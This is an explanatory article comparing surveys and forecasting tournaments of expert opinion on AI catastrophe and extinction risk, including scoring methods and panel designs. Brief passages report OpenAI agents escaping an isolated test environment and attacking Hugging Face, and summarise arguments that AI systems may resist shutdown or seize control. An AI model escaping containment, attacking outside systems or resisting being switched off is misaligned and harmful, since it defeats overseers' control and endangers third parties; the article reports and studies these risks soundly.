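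Half of the respondents (51 per cent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the team did not define the term. About 5 per cent of this group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think AGI inevitable. The latter were much more likely to complain of hype. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also keener to develop AI as quickly as possible and, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks.

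The team also borrowed questions from surveys of the British public. Only 9 per cent of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. But when both groups picked harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

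The comparison suggests that researchers are more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole but have much the same everyday worries. It is a loose comparison because the researchers came from all over the world and the public sample was British, although the UCL team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and elsewhere.

### How 3 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

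The UCL figure is a share of people, while the AI Impacts figure is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and are certain that it will increase fraud next year. If they all type "fraud" as their biggest worry, the share most worried about extinction is zero, yet the median probability of extinction is 5 per cent. If they all put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 but could not stop thinking about it, they would all name extinction instead.

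The 2023 AI Impacts survey had already found greater concern about false information alongside the 5 per cent median. These findings are in some tension, because a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from fraud or fake news. A researcher who believed the 5 per cent and worried in proportion to expected harm would have typed "extinction". Perhaps most people worry about what they see around them or what might happen soon, or perhaps many researchers don't hold the 5 per cent with much conviction. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is a reason to treat the 5 per cent as a rough impression. But neither 3 per cent nor any other number from the UCL survey can replace it, because the UCL team did not ask for probabilities.

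The AI Impacts figure may have risen since 2023. The group ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. The apparent doubling in 14 months may only reflect which version of the question somebody chose to quote, because the version about losing control already had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19 in 2023. Only about a tenth of the people contacted for the 2024 survey replied, compared with 15 per cent the year before.

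### The dispute between the two teams

The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) thinks AI Impacts asks the wrong kind of question. They object that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step away, and they think an open question shows that uncertainty better.

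Katja Grace of AI Impacts answers the complaint about forecasting by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, since a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on what they expect it to do. She also argues that even unreliable guesses can disprove a general statement. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, and that is false if thousands of researchers give it a substantial probability, however inaccurate their estimates are.

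The second answer is persuasive, but it shows only that there is no consensus that AI is safe. It gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 5 per cent to one of 2 or 15 per cent.

Grace in turn criticises the UCL team's response rate of 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in her own survey. She says the team did not report any efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, calls its choice of whom to survey opaque, and notes that it dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper answers the criticism about opacity by setting out the subject categories, the dates and the random selection, but it doesn't fully explain the dropped questionnaires. The team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, and it is odd that more than a thousand people would finish the survey without ticking it.

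Grace's comparison of response rates is a little unfair, since her 15 per cent counts everyone who answered at least one question. The closest UCL figure is the 7.6 per cent who started the survey. AI Impacts still had a higher completion rate, about 14 per cent compared with 5 per cent for UCL, and it did more to reduce and measure non-response bias. The UCL team accepts that its respondents probably selected themselves to some extent.

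AI Impacts therefore has the better sample, but UCL's question is better for finding out what researchers think about without prompting. UCL's advice to policymakers is harder to defend. O'Donovan and colleagues want them to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks", but a list of people's main worries doesn't show that low-ranked risks are improbable or that governments are already doing enough about them.

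### The AAAI's members

The AAAI, whose sceptical panel reported in 2009, published another report on the future of the field in March 2025 (AAAI 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote chapters on 17 topics, and the society invited its whole community to fill in a survey, which got 475 responses. Two-thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and 53 per cent were in North America.

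In this survey, 76 per cent doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 per cent wanted AGI under public control if private companies developed it. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

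Respondents could choose their topics, so fewer than 475 people may have answered each of these questions. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body. In the section on ethics and safety, misinformation was the leading ethical concern, at 75 per cent, followed by privacy at 58.75 and responsibility at 49.38. These percentages match 120, 94 and 79 people out of 160, and most of the section's other figures also fit that total, so only about a third of the respondents seem to have answered it. Those who skipped the section may well think differently about safety from those who answered it.

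Most respondents doubted the current route to AGI and didn't want to stop pursuing it, so in one sense they were calm. But most of the same respondents wanted AGI to be publicly owned, which suggests they thought it neither harmless nor impossible. None of these results is an estimate of the probability of losing control.

Opinion on a pause may also have moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This does not necessarily reverse the AAAI result, because slowing is a much milder proposal than a pause, and the same person could have opposed a pause in 2025 while supporting a slowdown.

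### Researchers who know the safety literature

Severin Field, a fellow on a Cambridge programme for AI safety research, emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 111 responded. Most of those emailed had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge programme, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

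Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as not being switched off. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5.

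Field describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The evidence is that people who agree with one statement in a set tend to agree with the others. This shows that the beliefs are correlated, but not that researchers fall into two separate groups. The average answer to "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13, close to the middle of the scale, and many people may hold a mixture of the two views.

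Most respondents (77 per cent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought these risks were overstated. Some must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they thought the danger was real but smaller than others say.

Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

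The differences between professions look larger, but they are based on very few people. Safety researchers gave "overstated" an average of 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Each of the safety researchers' nine averages is a whole number divided by seven, so there were apparently seven of them. Most came from one fellowship, so they can't represent safety researchers in general.

A larger group of safety specialists answered a survey in February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Half of them expected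 AGI, defined as systems able to do over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, by 2033.

This median is five times the one AI Impacts got in 2023 for AI-caused catastrophe within 100 years. Part of the gap may come from the question, which did not mention AI and so included other causes, such as nuclear war. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad future. But most of the gap surely comes from the guest list, because few people attend a summit on existential security if they think existential risks are negligible. Critics said the organisers had favoured one circle within the safety field and had circulated memos arguing for particular priorities. The organisers doubted that the memos affected the answers much.

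Even among these AI safety leaders, the apparent level of alarm depended on the question. When asked whether each risk should get more or less of their community's effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, but the average answer on takeover by AI systems leaned slightly towards less work. A newspaper could accurately report that AI safety leaders want less work on preventing an AI takeover, but that would not tell readers that the same leaders' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 25 per cent.

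### Interviews about an intelligence explosion

Surveys seldom record people's reasons, so for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to interviews and spoke to 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven worked at the companies with the most advanced AI models and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

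Twenty of the 25 people interviewed identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other danger. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

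That contrasts with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 47 per cent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. But the interviewers had looked for people who had published or thought about the subject, and people can call something an urgent risk without thinking it likely. In 16 of the interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Several of these people must also be among the 20 who called the automation of AI research a severe risk.

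Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. Company researchers also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, while a PhD student said that academics who raised them risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

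A sample of 25 people chosen in this way can't show how common any of these opinions is, and Field and colleagues don't say that it can. One of the researchers devised the main coding categories alone. For some of the counts, they used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose staff they interviewed.

The divide also does not fall strictly between companies and universities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) has authors from both, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. In the UCL survey, the share of researchers naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia, though people in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. "Industry" there means any firm, from a bank to a maker of medical scanners.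 Field and colleagues reserve "frontier" for five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Surveys that put all company staff together may hide the views of people at these frontier companies, whose knowledge is the most unusual.

### What company staff know and what they stand to gain

Staff at the leading companies can see models before the public does, and perhaps some that the public will never see. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected that if AI could do AI research, companies would keep it for their own use. Selling access would help competitors and take up computing power that the company could use for its own research.

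Staff also see failures that outsiders hear about only if a company discloses them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The public knows this because OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate.

Company staff also have the advantage of having watched the technology develop up close. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember objections from two and four years ago that "turned out to be false". This experience is evidence about the pace of progress, but weaker evidence about whether humans will lose control, which nobody has yet observed. People who have been right about progress several times may also become too confident about everything else. The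 sociologists' prediction that those closest to a technology will be the least certain about it does not fit these interviews well, since company staff seemed surer of the path ahead than academics did.

Company staff have a financial interest in what people believe about AI. Sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies depend on investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. Some critics also suspect that talk of extinction is a kind of advertising, or a distraction from harms the companies already cause. The AAAI report mentions this suspicion but questions whether a company benefits from claims that its product could end humanity.

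Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, described the opposite bias when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than in private. Both accounts could be right, because a company might exaggerate its systems' abilities to investors and play down their dangers to everyone else.

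Other insiders and safety researchers then gave warnings too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI companies and had published 12 of them by October. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

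Palisade says the people it interviewed are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams were over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they don't show how many of those people's colleagues are not.

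NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists three common reasons for staff who believe this to stay: the benefits may be worth the risk, safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems, and a rival would build the technology anyway. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger.

These justifications could bias people's estimates in either direction. An engineer who wants to keep their job has a motive to think the risk is small, while a member of a safety team has a motive to think it is large enough to make their work important. Anonymous interviews with staff from many kinds of teams are therefore more informative than public statements, and a survey of every researcher at one of the five companies would be even more informative.

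### Whether knowledge raises concern or concern leads to knowledge

In these studies, the people who have spent the most time on AI risk are usually the most worried about it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a higher median probability of extinction or a similar outcome than those who had thought little about them. The median at the safety summit was higher still.

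Field thinks scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, the safety specialists' figures deserve extra weight, just as a cardiologist's opinion of a heart murmur does. But people may study AI safety because they were already worried, in which case their figures mostly reflect the views they started with.

Selection alone could explain why safety researchers give higher estimates than AI researchers as a whole. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other 200 put it at 30 per cent. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in five of the second take up safety work, 8 safety researchers will say 5 per cent and 40 will say 30 per cent. The median is then 30 per cent among safety researchers and 5 per cent across the whole field, even though nobody has changed their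 estimate.

There is good evidence that this kind of selection happens. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading AI companies. The AAAI report describes how repeated disappointments taught AI researchers to avoid speculating about the future, so academics who worry about an intelligence explosion may keep quiet or leave. University departments could be calm about AI partly because of who stays.

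Field's test of familiarity can't distinguish between the two explanations. The four safety terms came from reviews of the safety literature, and the people who write that literature mostly think advanced AI is dangerous. Knowing the terms shows that somebody has read it. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so the link between knowledge and concern depends on the kind of knowledge.

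Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test because it assigned the reading at random. Each respondent got one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the magazine article.

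This is at most weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a sample that small could reveal only a large change. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of study.

People who were experts before AI safety existed as a career are a useful check, because their concern can't have drawn them into the field. Eric Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith sat on the sceptical 2009 panel, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in 2026 co-wrote, with Chan and colleagues, the paper on what to do if an intelligence explosion begins. Something other than career choice must explain their interest, and the obvious candidate is AI's progress since 2009. But nobody recorded what each panellist thought in 2009, and two people who happen to appear in all three places are not a representative sample of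 experts.

The evidence for selection is therefore stronger than the evidence that knowledge raises concern, though both effects could be real. Researchers could separate them by asking several thousand computer science students for their probabilities before they choose a speciality, and again five years later. If the future safety researchers gave higher figures at the start, that would show selection. If their figures then rose more than those of classmates who began with the same opinion, studying the subject probably changed their minds.

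## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

If worried people are more likely to become safety researchers, their high estimates may only reflect who chose the job. One way to avoid this bias is to ask people picked for their accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran contests in which volunteers spent a year or two predicting events such as foreign elections, protests and movements in the price of gold. The most accurate became known as superforecasters, and later research found that they stayed accurate on similar questions.

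Unlike people who fill in a survey, people in a forecasting tournament also write down their reasons, hear objections and decide whether to revise their numbers, and the organisers pay those who turn out to be right. The 2023 AI Impacts survey took about 16 minutes, so many of the answers were probably first impressions. Forecasts made after months of argument should be better considered, and the argument might also bring people closer together.

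### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, tested that hope in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

Karger described the recruitment in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. Karger calls the group a "convenience sample", and says that some of the experts had links to effective altruism and that they were younger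 on average than the word "expert" suggests.

The superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three declined, telling Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and that they would rather do something else, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks.

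The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anybody else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

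Everyone had to answer the questions on human extinction and other catastrophes, along with a random selection of questions about nearer events. Participants voted for the teammates who gave the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes.

Paying people for accuracy is fairly simple when the answer will arrive soon. The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but reports $r$, the expected penalty is

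$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report $r$, so the expected penalty is smallest when $r$ equals $p$. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30 per cent, 0.25 for reporting 50 per cent and 0.30 for reporting zero.

Because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the distant questions, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends. Forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and the organisers can score them as soon as that group has answered. If two teams cannot collude, and each expects the other to think hard about the question, each team's best guess at the other's answer should be its own honest estimate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris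 about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. People paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as people paid for predicting the events themselves, and both groups did better than people who earned nothing for accuracy.

One weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. If all superforecasters make the same mistake about AI, a participant who spots the mistake will lose points by assuming that the superforecasters have spotted it too.

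Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, lists the incentives as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys, but they matter less to the famous results than this suggests. Participants gave both their own beliefs about the distant risks and their guesses about other people's. According to Karger, the report mainly uses their own beliefs, which earned them nothing.

### What superforecasters and AI experts predicted

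Hadshar gives these medians for the two groups:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Neither covers permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts questions included. An AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive would count as neither, so the experts' 3 per cent and the 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey are estimates for different events.

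The AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and that of catastrophe nearly six times as high. This would surprise people who say that specialists are calmer than everybody else. The specialists were not just more pessimistic in general, because experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004 per cent.

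The two groups were closer on how capable AI would become. According to Karger, the median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. They disagreed much more about the effects of such systems. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in one year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 per cent.

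A follow-up survey supports this reading. Participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and then estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent, compared with 0.225 per cent for AI-caused extinction when the same people did not have to assume AGI. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent, so the two groups still differed by a factor of six under the same assumption.

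Estimates also differed widely within each group. The organisers looked at the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers. Among AI experts this was only five people, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts. Among superforecasters it was 16 people, whose median was 0.088 per cent. These low medians could be a sign that the best judges are the least worried, but they could also result from the scoring, since an expert who thinks like a superforecaster would get a high score whether or not superforecasters are right. Superforecasters scored better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew from years of discussing forecasts together. Both groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

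People who feared one danger tended to fear the others too, even when the dangers had little to do with each other. Karger thinks this is because participants differed in how fragile they believed the world to be. A forecast about AI may therefore depend partly on the forecaster's general opinion of how well societies cope with shocks, a subject on which machine learning specialists have no particular authority. Another explanation Karger points out is that people who expect great advances in AI may think these will make biological or nuclear disasters more likely.

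Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38 per cent against 0.074). Although they considered both AI outcomes unlikely, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. But when superforecasters imagined allocating $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the final survey. The simplest explanation is that they thought nuclear risk was the larger problem but AI was more underfunded.

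### What four months of argument achieved

Before any discussion, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent among AI experts and 0.5 per cent among superforecasters. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

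Nearly all of the movement was among the experts, and persuasion may not have caused it. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, so the first and last medians came from partly different people. There was also news about AI during those months, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put much weight on the change. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

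The participants had substantial arguments to consider. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. The worried side replied that AI systems might act first to stop people switching them off, that businesses and governments would hand over control because it was efficient, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

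But the debates varied in quality. Karger, who read them as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one type of exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and they would get no further.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over far too many questions. Many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, according to his account, which is quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

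Better debate might not have produced agreement, since a later project in which worried and sceptical forecasters spent much longer on AI alone also produced very little. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they have little fear of being proved wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. These findings fit the explanation, but they would also fit if AI will be very dangerous but not for some time. The explanation could also apply to sceptics, who had just as little to fear from being wrong about the distant future.

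The tournament also took place before ChatGPT was released. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most did not want to change their forecasts.

### The forecasts that people could check

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The probabilities in the table are the ones each group gave in 2022 to AI outcomes that later occurred. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

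| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

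Both groups were badly surprised, and the superforecasters more so. If one treats each result as a simple yes-or-no question, the average Brier penalty is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and said 50 per cent every time would have got 0.25. (This is a harsh test, because it leaves out the questions on which not much happened.)

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected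 faster progress than the superforecasters both in AI and in these two cases, so their better results on AI could come from knowledge of the subject or from a general tendency to expect rapid progress.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual could not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to trust a group's median over any one member's forecast, at least for questions of this kind.

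Forecasters have done better on AI when the deadline was closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a later survey with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecasts were 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Forecasters again underestimated progress, but by much less than in the 2022 tournament.

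### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on questions that had resolved by 2025, then compared the groups' estimates of long-run risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero.

Participants who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the near future. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. If two people make the same prediction for 2025, we can't use the outcome to tell which of them is right about 2100.

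The surprises in AI give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, since some of their confidence that the risk is low presumably rested on slow progress. But their conditional answers suggest that a typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about 1 per cent, and would need some further reason to go as high as the experts.

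Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. Suppose somebody starts with equal trust in the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and AI has not caused human extinction by then. The experts had given this outcome a 97 per cent chance and the superforecasters a 99.62 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the observer's trust in the superforecasters should rise from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.9962}{0.9962 + 0.97} \approx 50.7\%$$

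Decades of survival would therefore provide almost no evidence about which group had judged the risk better. The olympiad medal provided much stronger evidence about which group could predict AI's abilities, because the experts had given it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had. By the same calculation, that result would raise trust in the experts from 50 to 79 per cent, but only as forecasters of AI progress.

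Scorers normally get round this problem by collecting many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance to each of a thousand unrelated events, about 30 of them should happen. If the two groups disagreed by the same amount about a series of unrelated rare events, and none of them happened, it would take about 112 events for the evidence to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1. This method doesn't work for human extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to record that the experts were closer.

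Scoring rules also give forecasters very little reason to be careful with such small probabilities. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3 per cent but reports 0.38 per cent adds less than 0.0007 to their expected Brier penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, so another week of thought would barely improve the score.

There is also little research on how well anyone can tell a probability of 1 per cent from one in a million. Karger was planning experiments with rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to find out which ways of asking produce the most accurate answers. Such experiments are needed because the public's estimates of extinction risk in the tournament's own survey fell enormously when the organisers changed the answer format. But good judgement about lightning might not carry over to AI, because there is no record of past AGI outcomes comparable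 to insurers' long records of lightning deaths.

One argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have a proven record and may be less prone to the groupthink of a specialist field. But that record comes from ordinary geopolitics and may be of little use when a new technology is changing quickly, which is a reason to trust AI experts instead. The 2025 results do not settle which group to trust. Karger warns against assuming that the true probability lies between the two medians, because both could be too high or both too low.

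A policymaker may only need to work out whether the choice between the groups affects the decision. If a safety rule would be justified at a risk of 0.38 per cent, it would also be justified at 3 per cent, and the policymaker doesn't need to settle the dispute. If the rule would be justified only at 3 per cent, the decision depends on which group's estimate is closer to the truth, which is still unknown.

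### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament recorded opinions over four months. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about AI every month or so. Because the same people answer over several years, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. In surveys that use a new sample each time, such as those by AI Impacts, opinion could appear to change only because different people replied.

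LEAP began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 AI policy specialists and 60 superforecasters. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights the public members' answers to match the US population, which can correct for having too many graduates, for example, but not for having too many people who enjoy forecasting.

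Each round of questions, or "wave", has its own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes wave 4, which covered the idea that AI could speed up its own development. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes wave 9, which covered cybercrime, the decline of democracy and catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population.

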